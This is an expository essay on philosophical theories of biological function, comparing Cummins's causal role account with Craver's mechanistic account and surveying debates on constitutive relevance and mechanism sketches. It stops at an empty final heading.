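Craver called Cummins's analysis the canonical account of role functions and thought it captured one important sense of "function" in biology, but he complained that its central terms were too vague. Cummins never specified which kinds of system he had in mind, and there are many, including formal systems such as those logicians study, in which nothing pushes, binds or flows. Cummins's flow-chart test also did little to clarify what he meant by organisation, since a flow chart can represent almost any sort of organisation.

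The same vagueness affects Cummins's three measures of when an analysis is worth having. He did not explain what makes one capacity less sophisticated than another, or different in type. Craver accepted that the measures point to good explanations, but only as symptoms point to a disease. Someone could use the measures to recognise a good explanation without knowing what made it good.

He therefore proposed that the "system" in Cummins's formula should be a mechanism. The components become the mechanism's entities, and their capacities become its activities. To explain what sort of organisation a mechanism has, he considered wholes that have none.

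### Blood and gin

William Wimsatt, a philosopher of biology at the University of Chicago, had long studied when a whole is merely the sum of its parts. He argued in *Aggregativity* (1997) that we can understand the more interesting wholes by seeing how they fail to be mere aggregates. A property of a whole is an aggregate of its parts' properties if it meets four conditions. Craver applied these conditions to the volume of a glass of gin and to the circulatory system's delivery of goods to the tissues.

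| Condition for an aggregate | Volume of a glass of gin | Delivery by the circulatory system |
|---|---|---|
| Rearranging the parts, or swapping them for one another, makes no difference | Met: stirring leaves the volume as it was | Not met: kidneys cannot pump and hearts cannot filter |
| Adding or removing parts changes only the amount | Met: a sip lowers the volume, and pouring raises it | Not met: a surgeon can remove one kidney, but without the heart delivery stops |
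| Taking the whole apart and putting it together again makes no difference | Met: the gin can go into two glasses and back | Not met: vessels joined up at random may lead nowhere |
| The parts do not help or hinder one another in ways that affect the property | Met: one spoonful does nothing to the next | Not met: valves stop the blood that the heart has moved from running back |

The gin meets all four conditions and the circulatory system meets none. Craver concluded that the parts of a mechanism have an *active organisation*, by which he meant that particular parts act on particular others. It matters which parts act on which, and where, when, how much and how often.

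The gin example works only if we divide the gin in a certain way. Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, points out that volumes need not add up when one substance dissolves in another. Gin is mostly alcohol and water, and half a litre of pure alcohol mixed with half a litre of water makes about 35 millilitres less than a litre. So the volume of the gin is an aggregate of the volumes of its spoonfuls but not of the volumes of its ingredients. Mass, energy, momentum and electric charge are among the very few properties that are aggregates however we divide the thing that has them.

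This account gives a better answer to one of the old counterexamples. Cummins could say only that explaining an animal's weight by the weights of its organs is uninteresting. If functions require a mechanism, the heart has no function in producing the animal's weight, because that weight is the sum of its parts' weights, however the animal is divided. Much the same is true of the general noise of the circulatory system.

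But the requirement does not exclude clouds, because the stages of the water cycle have to happen in a certain order and in certain places, which is the kind of organisation that gin lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy even uses the warming of the Earth by greenhouse gases as one of its examples of a mechanism. Craver's account thus gives clouds a role in watering a continent. This would be a problem only if roles were meant to be purposes, and Craver did not treat them that way.

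It can also be hard to tell whether something is an aggregate. One of Wimsatt's examples is a row of amplifiers that each multiply the signal they receive. If they multiply by 2, 3 and 5, the row multiplies by 30 in any order, so the total amplification behaves like an aggregate even though it is a product and not a sum. But real amplifiers have a maximum output, so their order can matter. Suppose, with invented figures, that amplifier A multiplies by 10 up to a maximum output of 5 volts, and B multiplies by 2 up to a maximum of 20 volts. A 1-volt signal comes out at 10 volts if it goes through A first, but at 5 volts if it goes through B first.

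The order would make no difference for a signal of a tenth of a volt, so an engineer who had tested only faint signals would think that an amplifier's place in the row never mattered. Wimsatt thinks such mistakes are common, because scientists tend to study systems under the conditions in which the systems behave most simply. Anyone who concludes that a part's position doesn't affect what it contributes should say over what range of conditions that holds.

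### Place and timing as evidence

Craver held that spatial and temporal organisation make it possible for the parts to act on one another as they do. Spatial organisation includes their sizes, shapes, locations and connections. The heart, for example, is hollow and can squeeze like a bellows. It lies between the great vein from the body and the artery to the lungs, and between the vein from the lungs and the aorta, which supplies the rest of the body. Temporal organisation is the order, rate and duration of what the parts do. Blood has to pass through the lungs before it goes to the tissues, or it would arrive without fresh oxygen.

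Investigators can therefore use anatomy and timing to test a claim about function. Harvey did this in 1628, in the treatise on the heart that Craver uses as his historical example. Many physicians of the time followed Galen in thinking that the body continually made new blood from food and that the tissues used it up. But the valves in the veins open only towards the heart, so veins are unsuited to carrying blood outwards to the tissues.

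The heart's pumping rate was even harder to reconcile with Galen's view. By modern figures, a resting adult's heart pumps about 70 millilitres of blood per beat, at about 70 beats a minute. That is 4.9 litres a minute, roughly all the blood in the body, or nearly 300 litres an hour. Nobody eats enough to make that much new blood. Harvey's own estimates were lower but supported the same argument. So the heart could not have had the role of sending out newly made blood, and the best remaining explanation was that it recirculated the same blood.

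Evidence of this kind is better at ruling roles out than at establishing them. A part in the wrong place, or one that acts too slowly, cannot do the job. But the heart's thump comes from the right place at the right moment in every beat and does not help move the blood. To find out whether a part makes a difference, scientists usually have to interfere with it. Craver noted that Wimsatt's conditions also serve as a list of experiments, in which scientists remove a part, add another, move it, or swap it for something else, and see whether the whole still works. He did not say how to interpret an experiment in which nothing changes because the part has a backup, as the left kidney does.

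Craver was also wary of the box-and-arrow diagrams that psychologists and biologists often use to present a theory. A box marked "filter" may be useful early in an investigation, when nobody knows what does the filtering. But often one can't tell from the label how anything in the actual mechanism could fill the role. He held that a statement of function is only as precise as the available description of the mechanism's organisation. Cummins was happier with such diagrams because he treated analysing a capacity and finding the parts as separate jobs.

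### Four descriptions of the heart

People describe what the heart does in the circulatory system in several ways. Craver lists four, beginning with the one that mentions most of the heart's surroundings:

1. It distributes oxygen and calories to the body.
2. It pumps blood through the circulatory system.
3. It expels blood.
4. It contracts.

The heart could not do any of the first three things by itself. It needs blood to expel, vessels that form a loop so that the blood can circulate, and lungs where the blood can pick up oxygen to distribute. To say that the heart does these things is to give *contextual descriptions*, which describe what a part does by its contribution to the mechanism that contains it. They can be more or less contextual, depending on how many things outside the part they mention.

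The heart can contract without any of this. "It contracts" is an *isolated description*. To give one, we draw a line around the part and describe only what happens at a few points of contact with the outside, which Craver calls interfaces. The heart also gives off heat and sound across that line, but we leave them out because neither matters to circulation. So although an isolated description doesn't mention the wider mechanism, we need some idea of that mechanism to decide which of the heart's inputs and outputs to include.

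A *constitutive description* describes the smaller parts and activities that make up what a component does. For the heart, these would be muscle cells shortening together, and for the kidney's filtering, tiny knots of blood vessels, tubules, pores and differences in salt concentration. The isolated description specifies what this lower-level explanation has to account for. Physiologists can explain how the heart contracts by looking inside it, but to explain how it distributes oxygen, they also have to study the lungs.

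The three kinds of description are ways of looking at one activity, and Craver did not think they correspond to three layers of nature. We can describe a muscle cell's shortening contextually, as part of the heartbeat, or constitutively, by the proteins that slide past each other inside the cell. Craver's slogan for the method was "Up for roles, down for mechanisms". He thought biologists fully understand an activity only when they have all three descriptions and the descriptions fit together.

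William Bechtel had proposed a similar three-part scheme in 1986, but he made the highest level the environment to which an organism is well or badly adapted. Craver dropped adaptation because he wanted the scheme to cover diseases. High blood pressure and hardening of the arteries also have mechanisms, whose parts contribute to something bad for the patient.

The distinction also exposes an ambiguity in Cummins, who wrote in 1983 that a function is a capacity "singled out by its role in an analysis" of what the containing system can do. This could mean that the function is the capacity itself, and the role only picks it out from the part's many other capacities, or that the function is the role. A spark plug's capacity is to make sparks, and its role is to ignite the fuel at a certain moment in the engine's cycle. A person can know either without the other, and Craver held that a complete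 account of a part's function includes both.

Cummins's 1975 formula doesn't specify how much context a description of a function should include. It seems to treat the function as the capacity, since it defines the function as what the part can do in the system. But the formula is usually filled in with "pump blood", the second of Craver's four descriptions, which already mentions something outside the heart.

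Whether function means capacity or role sometimes affects which function a component has. The heart's two lower chambers, the ventricles, both pump blood, the right one to the lungs and the left one to the rest of the body. If their function is the capacity to pump, they have the same function, and the difference between them belongs to the account of how the whole system works, but if their function is their role, they have different functions. Cardiologists would certainly not regard the ventricles as interchangeable, which suggests that they usually have the role in mind.

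### Whether a role explains anything

For Cummins, the function of the heart helps to explain how the blood circulates. Craver agreed, but he thought that we can also explain the heart's pumping by showing what it contributes to circulation.

Craver took the framework for this from Salmon, who had argued that we explain an event by showing how it fits into the network of causes. Salmon had described two ways to do this. An *etiological* explanation cites earlier causes, as when a doctor attributes a patient's heart disease to smoking and diet. A *constitutive* explanation describes the mechanism inside the thing. Craver pointed out that we can also fit an activity into the network by describing the larger mechanism in which it takes part. He called this *contextual explanation*, and thought that we learn from it what the activity is for.

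The obvious objection is that a contextual explanation explains a cause by its effects. Blood reaches the tissues only after the heart has contracted, so its arrival cannot have made the heart contract. Philosophers became suspicious of purposes partly because they seemed to require later events to influence earlier ones. Craver replied that a contextual explanation mentions later stages of the mechanism without claiming that they produce earlier ones. Except in ordinary cases of feedback, later stages do not affect earlier ones.

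This answers the worry about backward causation, but not the doubt about whether anything has been explained. If a driver's heart attack causes a traffic jam, the jam shows where the heart attack fits into the network of causes, but nobody would say it explains the heart attack. So tracing an event's effects is not enough. Craver's contextual explanations also require a containing mechanism whose overall activity we already want to understand. Someone who finds a spark plug on a bench and learns how it fits into an engine does understand something new about it, because they now know what it does in the engine, but they still don't know why it is on the bench or how it makes a spark. It is reasonable to call this an explanation, provided nobody takes it to answer those other questions.

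The account depends on the investigator's interests because the containing mechanism has to be one that matters to us, as Craver openly acknowledged. He thought it sounds absurd to say the heart is for making glub-blub noises only because no suitable mechanism comes to mind. The absurdity disappears if we think of a doctor's diagnosis, or of how hearing develops before birth. Cummins had tried to avoid this result. Craver (2013), in *Functions and Mechanisms*, later generalised the point, writing that functional description relies in the end on an observer's decisions about what matters in a system. A description of a mechanism's organisation can therefore show how a part contributes to a given activity, but not which activities deserve attention.

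### Broken parts, and Davies's parallel account

In 1999 Valerie Hardcastle again raised the objection that Cummins's account gets broken parts wrong. Craver thought that his own version might seem even more exposed to it, because a broken part has no working place in any mechanism. He answered that we ascribe a function to a broken part indirectly, through its type. We can still recognise a diseased kidney by its position in the torso, its connections to the renal artery and vein, its shape and its tissue. We can then say what role kidneys play in a mechanism of that type, and see that this one does not play it.

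This extends Amundson and Lauder's answer about malformed hearts and supplies the standard they left out: how the mechanism generally works, how it "preferably" works, or how it works in whatever case we want to understand. None of these is very secure. In a population where most old people have hardened arteries, hardened arteries are part of how the mechanism generally works in old age. If the standard is a preference, the patient's kidney is defective because of what we would like kidneys to do, whereas Millikan wanted a fact about the kidney itself.

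Hardcastle also complained that on Cummins's account a small difference between two species' bodies gives their organs different functions. A fish's heart pumps blood to the gills and from there straight to the body, whereas a mammal's blood returns to the heart from the lungs before going to the rest of the body. Craver accepted that the two hearts have different roles. He recommended describing roles as more or less closely analogous instead of asking whether they are the same, and noted that the same difficulty arises in judging whether causes or inner mechanisms are the same.

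In the same year as Craver's paper, Paul Sheldon Davies defended a parallel account in his book *Norms of Nature*. He too kept Cummins's basic idea and answered the familiar counterexamples by restricting the kinds of system to which it applies. But Davies was not a pluralist. He argued that philosophers should give up selected effect functions altogether, partly because they are redundant. A population of animals is itself a system with a capacity to evolve, and a trait that helps its bearers reproduce contributes to that capacity. Selected effect functions would then be one variety of causal role function. This may well be right, but it is no reason to stop talking about them, since a variety of causal role function can still be worth distinguishing from the others.

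Davies also accepted that a causal role account does not allow for malfunction. We call a stopped heart defective, he suggested, because experience has taught us to expect hearts to pump. He thought that selected effect theorists faced the same problem, because they group hearts by the effect that selection favoured. A heart that cannot pump would then fall outside the group and have no function to fail to perform. This argument is weak, because we can define a kind by what most of its past members did without requiring every member to be able to do it.

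### The two accounts compared

Craver described his account as a synthesis of Cummins's analysis with work on mechanisms. He allowed that there may be other kinds of role function, as long as their proponents explain what sort of organisation they involve. The remaining disagreement is mostly about where the organisation belongs. Craver includes the organisation in the part's function, while Cummins puts it in the explanation of the whole system and treats the function as one of the capacities that the explanation cites. The table applies both accounts to the heart, including some cases that neither philosopher discussed.

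| | Causal role function (Cummins) | Mechanistic role function (Craver) |
|---|---|---|
| What we attribute to the heart | The capacity to pump, which physiologists cite to explain how the circulatory system carries food, oxygen and waste | Pumping, together with the heart's place in the mechanism: its connections to particular vessels, and its filling and emptying in a set order and at a suitable rate |
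| What counts as a system | Anything with a capacity that we can analyse into other, organised capacities | A mechanism, whose parts act on one another in space and time |
| What evidence bears on the claim | Evidence that the heart can pump in this system, and that its pumping helps to explain circulation | The same evidence, and specifically the heart's size, shape, connections and timing, and the results of removing, moving or replacing parts |
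| The right and left ventricles | Can share one function, to pump | Have different roles, because they send blood to different places |
| The heart's share of the animal's weight | A function only by way of an analysis too simple to be of interest, with no sharp line to exclude it | No role, because weight is an aggregate |
| A heart that has stopped for good | Does not have the function of pumping, because it cannot pump | Has the role that hearts generally or preferably play, but fails to play it |
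| A flow chart of circulation that leaves out the anatomy | Can be a complete analysis of the capacity, though it does not show which organ does what | A rough draft, until someone shows how the organs fill the roles |

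## 2007 to 2021: testing whether a part belongs to the mechanism

To describe a part's place in a mechanism, we first have to know that the part belongs to it. A brain contains blood vessels, connective tissue and neurons involved in other tasks, and only some of its contents belong to the mechanism for, say, recognising a face. Philosophers use the term *constitutive relevance* for the relation between a mechanism's behaviour and the parts whose activities make up that behaviour. Craver's 2001 paper suggested experiments that could help to find such parts but did not specify which results would be enough to show that a part belongs. He proposed a test in his 2007 book, *Explaining the Brain*.

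### Changing the part and changing the whole

Let s be a whole that does ψ, and let x be an item that does φ. As Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, restate the test, x's φ-ing is constitutively relevant to s's ψ-ing if

1. x is part of s,
2. in the conditions relevant to the explanation we want, some change to x's φ-ing changes s's ψ-ing, and
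3. in those conditions, some change to s's ψ-ing changes x's φ-ing.

Craver called this *mutual manipulability*. He counted a part as irrelevant if neither kind of change has an effect. If only one does, the result is undecided.

The 2021 paper's example is the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose neurons and connections biologists have completely mapped. The worm backs away when someone taps its head. ALML, one of its touch-sensitive neurons, lies inside the worm and so meets the first condition. It meets the second if disabling it stops a tapped worm from reversing, or if stimulating it with a current makes an untouched worm reverse. It meets the third if an experimenter taps a normal worm and records ALML firing as the worm backs away. Brain imaging works in the same direction, since researchers give a volunteer a task and see where blood flow changes.

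The third condition matters because interfering with a part can be misleading. Craver and Bechtel (2007), in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, note that even if damaging an item spoils the behaviour of the whole, the item may be only a background condition, something the mechanism needs to work but that is not part of it.

The heart of someone recalling a list of words is part of the person, and stopping it stops the recall. Mental effort can also change the heart's activity, raising its rate by a few beats a minute. The heart therefore meets the third condition if the test is read literally, and counts as part of the mechanism of word recall, even though that condition ought to exclude an organ that pumps with or without a memory task. We could avoid this by taking s to be the brain instead of the person, but that assumes we already know where the mechanism is. Even if the heart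 rate stayed perfectly steady, the result would only be "undecided", because stopping the heart does affect recall.

Cell biologists made a similar distinction when they looked for the mechanism that makes proteins. Craver and Bechtel report that the number of microsomes, small structures in the cell, was correlated with how much the cell secreted, which suggested that microsomes belonged to the mechanism. The number of mitochondria was not, so biologists left them out, even though mitochondria supply most of the energy cells need to make proteins. Like the heart, mitochondria support many processes and are not specially involved in this one.

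### Why nobody can intervene on a whole

Craver required the changes in his test to be ideal interventions, a notion he took from James Woodward's theory of causation. Suppose we want to know whether a falling barometer needle causes storms. We can't find out by lowering the air pressure, because low pressure moves the needle and also brings storms by a separate route. We have to move the needle by hand. On Woodward's definition, an intervention on X with respect to Y must change X, override X's other causes, affect Y only through X, and be independent of anything that causes Y by another route.

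Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, argued that nothing can meet this definition when X is the behaviour of a whole and Y is the activity of one of the parts that make it up. Their example is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. Potassium ions leave certain cells, the pressure in the cells drops, and their tissue collapses. The argument goes like this:

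1. The folding depends on these changes so completely that it cannot differ unless at least one of them does.
2. So whatever causes a change in the folding also causes a change in at least one of the parts.
3. It must do so by changing the folding, which then changes the part, or by changing the part, which then changes the folding, or by changing both along separate routes.
4. On either of the first two options, a whole and its part are cause and effect, which most mechanists deny.
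5. The remaining option breaks Woodward's rule that an intervention on X may affect Y only through X.

A touch on the leaf is therefore like low air pressure. It affects both the folding and the potassium, so it is not an intervention on the folding with respect to the potassium.

Step 4 is hard to reject. Craver and Bechtel borrow the philosopher David Lewis's example that saying a whole sentence does not cause you to say its first half. They add an example from the eye, where a pigment changes shape in response to light. This change causes an electrical signal in the cell, but it does not cause the conversion of light into signals, because it is a stage of that conversion. Bert Leuridan, however, rejected step 4 and treated constitutive relevance as causation in both directions. Baumgartner and Gebharter point out that this leads to causal loops in which a thing and its own parts influence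 each other instantly.

Baumgartner and Gebharter concluded that, on Craver's test, nothing is ever constitutively relevant to anything. Their conclusion depends on reading the test as a necessary condition as well as a sufficient one. Craver and colleagues reply that Craver offered it only as a sufficient condition, and his wording supports them, since he left mixed results undecided. But this defence is limited, because if no experiment can meet the third condition, the test never identifies a component, even if components exist.

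Baumgartner and Gebharter also tried to repair the test. They started from Woodward's later, looser definition of intervention, which lets an intervention on a whole change its parts too. They then required that a cause be able to change strictly before its effect, so wholes and parts no longer count as causes of each other. This removes the contradiction but leaves a problem about evidence. If every touch changes both the leaf and the cells, the two changes might be separate effects of touching, as the needle's fall and the storm are separate effects of low pressure.

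An intervention is "fat-handed" if it influences something by more than one route. Their solution was to look for more causes of the folding. If the folding and the changes in the cells were separate effects, someone should eventually find a way to fold the leaf without affecting the cells. If every cause anyone finds also affects the cells, the best explanation is that the changes in the cells make up the folding. Şerban and Holm, in *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, describe a later version, the No De-Coupling account, on which we posit constitution because it best explains why nobody can separate the folding from the changes in the cells.

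This is a sensible way to argue that a whole depends on certain parts, although a single exception could overturn the conclusion. It is less clear that scientists reason this way. A neuroscientist who has disabled, stimulated and recorded from ALML will usually consider that enough to show it is part of the mechanism, without having searched for every possible cause of a worm's retreat. Baumgartner and Gebharter did not claim to have shown that their criterion matches scientific practice.

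### Between the input and the output

Emily Prychitko (2019), in *The Causal Situationist Account of Constitutive Relevance*, set out the difficulty as three claims from Craver's book: experiments across levels establish constitutive relevance, these experiments are interventions, and there is no causation between a mechanism and its components. She thought no existing account accommodated all three.

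The 2021 revision keeps them together by redescribing the experiments. When an experimenter taps the worm, she intervenes on the input to a process, ψ-in, and the worm's reversal is the output, ψ-out. The behaviour of the whole is the process that leads from input to output, and a component is something that lies causally between the two. Harinen (2014), in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*, had already called this idea "causal inbetweenness". Craver had written in 2007 that such experiments aim to show that a part's activity is causally between the inputs and the outputs, although he still described the experimenter as intervening on the whole.

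Craver and colleagues now ask for four things, which together are enough to show that x's φ-ing is constitutively relevant:

- *Inhibition.* If the experimenter supplies the input while preventing x from φ-ing, the output changes or does not occur.
- *Stimulation.* If she makes x φ, the output occurs.
- *Activation.* If she supplies the input and the output follows, she also detects x φ-ing.
- *Matching.* The φ-ing that she blocks or stimulates is of the same kind as the φ-ing that the input normally produces, and their ranges of values overlap.

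None of these involves an intervention on a whole, so Baumgartner and Gebharter's argument no longer applies. The matching condition is new. Brushing a worm's head makes the neuron ALML fire faster, and making ALML fire fast enough can poison and kill the neuron. This doesn't show that ALML's firing lies between the brushing and the neuron's death, because no brushing makes it fire that fast. The kind of activity matters too. If a tap makes a neuron fire in bursts, getting the worm to turn by driving the neuron at a steady 80 pulses a second doesn't show that the bursts have any effect. Craver and colleagues admit that they have no general account of when two activities are of the same kind or when their values overlap enough.

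Matching also rules out the heart in the recall task. Recall fails when the heart stops, but the task only makes the heart beat slightly faster, and these heart rates are very different. The heart also fails the stimulation condition, because speeding it up does not make anyone say the words on the list.

It is harder to define what it is for one event to lie causally between two others. Hans Reichenbach proposed in 1956 that B lies between A and C if, roughly,

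P(C | B) > P(C | A) and P(C | A and B) = P(C | B)

so that B makes C more likely than A does, and once we know that B has happened, learning about A tells us nothing more about C. Salmon's objection was that things sometimes happen the hard way. Suppose, with invented figures, that a footballer's shots go in 30 percent of the time, but only 2 percent of the time when they hit the referee's head. If one goes in off the referee, the bounce was clearly between the kick and the goal, yet 2 percent is less than 30. Craver and colleagues therefore add that a continuous process must lead from A through B to C, each stage helping to produce the next. They leave open what "produce" means, which is awkward because many biological mechanisms work by blocking something or by removing a block.

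### What the revision gives up

The revised test drops the requirement that x be part of s. Craver and colleagues treat s, where there is one, as a name for whatever takes part in the process. This suits mechanisms that don't belong to a single object, such as signalling between two nerve cells or the scattering of light that makes the sky blue. It also lets a mechanism extend beyond a person's body. When someone adds a column of figures on paper, the carried digit they write down may pass the test as easily as a neuron does.

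A larger concession is that the experiments now establish only ordinary causal claims. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, deny that the revision keeps the spirit of the original, which was meant to explain constitution as a non-causal relation. Craver and colleagues still distinguish a process from its stages, but that distinction comes from how they define the behaviour of the whole, and no experiment tests it. Their account of betweenness also covers only particular events, such as one worm's retreat from one tap, and they leave extending it to types of event for later work. Claims about function are usually about types, since biologists want to know what ALML does in worms generally.

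The test also misses some genuine components, which is why its authors call it sufficient but not necessary. One of their examples is a bicycle's bottom bracket, the part of the frame that holds the spindle between the pedals. Without it, pedalling does not move the bicycle. But nobody can make the bicycle move by acting on the bracket, and pedalling does not change the bracket. The table shows how the experiments apply to the bracket, to ALML and to the heart during word recall.

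| | ALML, when a worm backs away from a tap | Heart, when a person recalls words | Bottom bracket, when a rider pedals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply the input with the item disabled | No reversal | No recall | No forward motion |
| Activate the item by itself | The worm reverses | No words come | Nothing to activate |
| Supply the input and observe the item | It fires | It beats slightly faster, if it changes at all | It stays as it was |

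The heart and the bracket get nearly the same results, though Craver and colleagues count the bracket as a component and most people would call the heart a background condition. They say the bracket lies between pedalling and motion because it is part of the turning of the spindle, which lies between them. One could equally say that a supply of fresh blood is part of a neuron's firing. So causal betweenness separates components from background conditions only if we can already tell which stable things belong to the events in the chain. Craver and colleagues accept that there may be more than one way to lie between an input and an output.

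The inhibition experiment can also miss a component that has a backup. Inhibiting the left kidney, for example, usually shows no effect if the right one is healthy. The same may happen with ALML, which has a partner called ALMR that also responds to touch on the head. One rival account handles such cases better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as the view that a component is an indispensable part of some set of conditions that is sufficient for the behaviour, though other sets would also be sufficient. The left kidney qualifies because some sufficient set contains it and not the right one. But this account may have difficulty distinguishing parts that make a difference from parts that are merely present whenever the behaviour occurs.

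### What the capacity account offers instead

Cummins gave no experimental test for components. Under his formula, an item counts as a component if an adequate explanation of the system's capacity cites what the item can do. The bottom bracket meets this condition because we cannot explain how pedalling moves a bicycle without mentioning something that holds the spindle in place and lets it turn. The left kidney also meets it, whether or not there is a right one. The objection about interventions does not arise, because the formula does not require any.

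The heart is a harder case for Cummins. He distinguished parts of a system from things that merely aid it, as his remark about glial cells shows. A psychologist's flow chart of word recall would have boxes for storing and searching for words, but none for pumping blood. But a fuller explanation could cite pumping because it keeps the neurons supplied, and Cummins's three measures would not count against it, since pumping is much cruder than remembering and very different in type.

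A defender of Cummins could say that the heart's pumping doesn't explain recall in particular, because it helps a person recall words in the same way that it helps them read, add or stay awake. This is a better reason for leaving the heart out than any the revised test provides. It also keeps the bracket in, because a bicycle without one can still coast, steer and brake. But it would exclude the rest of the frame, which a bicycle needs for everything it does, and few mechanics would call the frame a background condition.

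A defender of the capacity account can use Craver's experiments as evidence. Two flow charts of word recall may predict the same answers and mistakes but assign the search for the word to different groups of neurons. Researchers have to stimulate, disable or record from those neurons to choose between the charts.

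## 2011 to 2026: whether the mechanistic account replaces the capacity account

If we can use recordings from neurons to choose between two flow charts, a flow chart of a mental capacity may be only a rough description of the brain, as Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argued in 2011. If they were right, Cummins's kind of explanation is an incomplete version of Craver's. But their argument is about how we explain what a system can do. It does not show that functions depend less on investigators' interests when we describe mechanisms, and Craver himself thinks they depend on those interests no less.

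### Functional analysis as an unfinished mechanism

Functional analysis explains a capacity through simpler ones. On the usual view, it is a distinct kind of explanation that psychologists can complete without consulting neuroscientists. Piccinini summarised the 2011 paper's case against this view in a blog post, *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, before the paper appeared. He wrote that a functional analysis is a sketch of a mechanism that omits some of its structure, and that it becomes a full mechanistic explanation once someone fills in the missing structure. On this account, psychologists and neuroscientists are describing aspects of the same mechanisms.

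Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, reconstructs the reasoning. Simplified, it runs:

1. A functional analysis explains behaviour by what happens inside an organism. A mechanistic explanation cites the same sort of happenings, together with the parts involved in them.
2. These happenings and parts depend on each other. Nothing gets stored, for instance, unless something stores it.
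3. So an explanation that leaves out the parts leaves out some of what the behaviour depends on.
4. Explanations that describe the same kind of dependence belong to the same kind.
5. So a functional analysis is a mechanistic explanation with something missing.

Critics mostly accept the second claim, but they deny that an explanation must mention two things together just because they cannot exist apart. For example, a coin cannot have a shape without a size, yet its shape alone can explain why it rolls.

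*Psychology and Neuroscience* (2022) raises a different objection, that Piccinini and Craver use claims about what explanations should be like to support a claim about what functional analyses are. The objection is fair, because even if explanations should have a certain feature, it does not follow that a functional analysis without it is incomplete.

### Searching a list in memory

Lawrence Shapiro replied to Piccinini and Craver in 2017 by citing an experiment the psychologist Saul Sternberg ran in the 1960s. Sternberg showed people a short list of numbers and, after a delay, a test number. They pulled one of two levers to indicate whether the test number had been on the list. Sternberg's explanation can be drawn as a row of boxes joined by arrows: take in the test number, compare it with the remembered list, decide, respond.

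The comparison could work in at least two ways. People might stop when they find a match, or they might always check every entry in the list before answering. Suppose, in round figures, that one comparison takes 40 milliseconds and everything else takes 400. For a list of n numbers, someone who checks every entry takes 400 + 40n milliseconds. Someone who stops at a match takes the same time if the test number is absent. If it is present, they make (n + 1)/2 comparisons on average, so they take an average of 420 + 20n milliseconds.

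| Numbers on the list | Check every entry | Stop at a match, number absent | Stop at a match, number present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 480 ms | 480 ms | 460 ms |
| 4 | 560 ms | 560 ms | 500 ms |
| 6 | 640 ms | 640 ms | 540 ms |

Sternberg found that people took equally long whether or not the number was on the list. He concluded that they unconsciously check the whole list, even if they find a match partway through.

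Shapiro pointed out that this explains, without mentioning any part of the brain, why people do not answer faster when the number is present. Naming the neurons would not improve the answer to that question. Rumana agrees, and thinks the same holds whenever we ask why one thing happened rather than another. To explain why Socrates died rather than lived, we need only mention the poison, but a complete explanation of his death would have to include everything that made a difference to any feature of it.

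Answering some questions about the experiment does require information about structure. For example, Sternberg's model does not explain why a comparison takes 40 milliseconds rather than 4. A reader who commented on *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches* made the similar point that a purely functional explanation cannot supply the actual timing of a physical system's operations.

The model might also be false. People could compare the test number with all the entries at once, sharing a fixed amount of processing among the comparisons. With five entries, each comparison would run at a fifth of the speed and take 200 milliseconds, the same time as five comparisons in a row. Response times would not distinguish the two processes, but brain recordings might.

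This supports Piccinini and Craver on an important point. Sternberg's model is a claim about what happens inside people, so neuroscientists can refute it, and psychologists who ignore their findings risk being wrong. But evidence for an explanation does not have to be part of the explanation. For example, a historian may use the ink to date a letter even if the ink has nothing to do with why someone wrote it.

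### One analysis for many brains

Daniel Weiskopf in 2011 and Alexander Rosenberg in 2018 defended functional analysis by appealing to multiple realisation, the idea that differently built systems can do the same thing in the same way. If an octopus or a computer also searched its whole list before answering, one functional analysis would explain all three cases, but a description of human neurons would explain only the human case.

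The philosopher Jaegwon Kim had doubted that such shared explanations are reliable. His example was jade, a name for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Both are tough and look green, but they are different substances, so tests on jadeite do not tell us what nephrite will do. This is a good reason to test the octopus separately, but it does not count against a shared explanation if the octopus passes.

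Neuroscientists also have cases in which a part is more stable than its activity, since one brain region may take part in many activities. Rumana sees no conflict between these cases and those in which the activity stays the same while the parts vary. Because both occur, scientists have reasons to describe parts and activities separately.

Rumana therefore thinks that the mechanism sketch argument fails for explanations of general types of behaviour and for questions about why one thing happened rather than another. It succeeds only for a complete explanation of a single event, such as one participant's pull on a lever, because such an explanation has to include everything that made a difference. This is a much narrower result than Piccinini and Craver wanted, because psychologists and biologists mostly want to know what people or hearts can do in general, and most claims about function are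 general too.

Mechanists could avoid the retreat by using "mechanism" so loosely that any set of interacting states counts, even if no one can locate them in the system. Sternberg's model would then describe a mechanism, but so would nearly any functional analysis, and mechanists would no longer require anything that Cummins left out.

People who want to keep the two kinds of explanation apart still face a practical problem. *Modeling and the autonomy of psychology* raises the question of how far a psychological model and a neural model can diverge in the causal structure they attribute to the mind, and what to do when they disagree. A psychological model can harmlessly leave out the neurons, but if it has two separate stages where the brain has one indivisible process, it is hard to see how both descriptions could be right.

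### What makes an answer correct

Rumana thinks there is a better reason to regard functional analysis as distinct. Sternberg's participants nearly always pulled the *correct* lever, and which lever was correct depended partly on things outside them. Ink marks formed digits, the digits stood for numbers, the test number was or was not on the list, and the instructions determined which lever meant yes. A participant who misheard the instructions and swapped the levers might search the list perfectly and still get every answer wrong.

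On this view, a functional analysis shows that steps in the person correspond to steps in the task, and so explains how people meet the standard the task sets. For example, the person registers the digits and works out which numbers they stand for. The correspondence need not be exact in both directions. The task doesn't require anyone to check the whole list, so only an experiment could reveal that people do.

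Rumana concludes that functional analysis describes something mechanistic explanation omits if a task exists independently of whatever performs it, but that the difference disappears if a task is only what some mechanism does or was selected to do. The lever example favours independent tasks, because no examination of a participant's brain could show which lever the experimenter had designated for yes. But a mechanist can treat the instructions as part of what needs explaining, and then explain the participant's success by the brain and the situation together. So the standard of correctness does add something, but perhaps both sides can use it.

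This dispute has limited bearing on the functions of *components*. Even on Cummins's account, Sternberg's model explains something people can do but does not yet assign a function to any part of the brain. If a neuroscientist claimed that a certain group of neurons does the comparing, Cummins and Craver would both want evidence. They would still disagree about whether the neurons' function is just to compare, or to compare at a particular place and stage in the search. The mechanism sketch argument does not settle this disagreement, because a complete explanation can include the place and stage without making them part of the function.

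### Who decides what a mechanism is for

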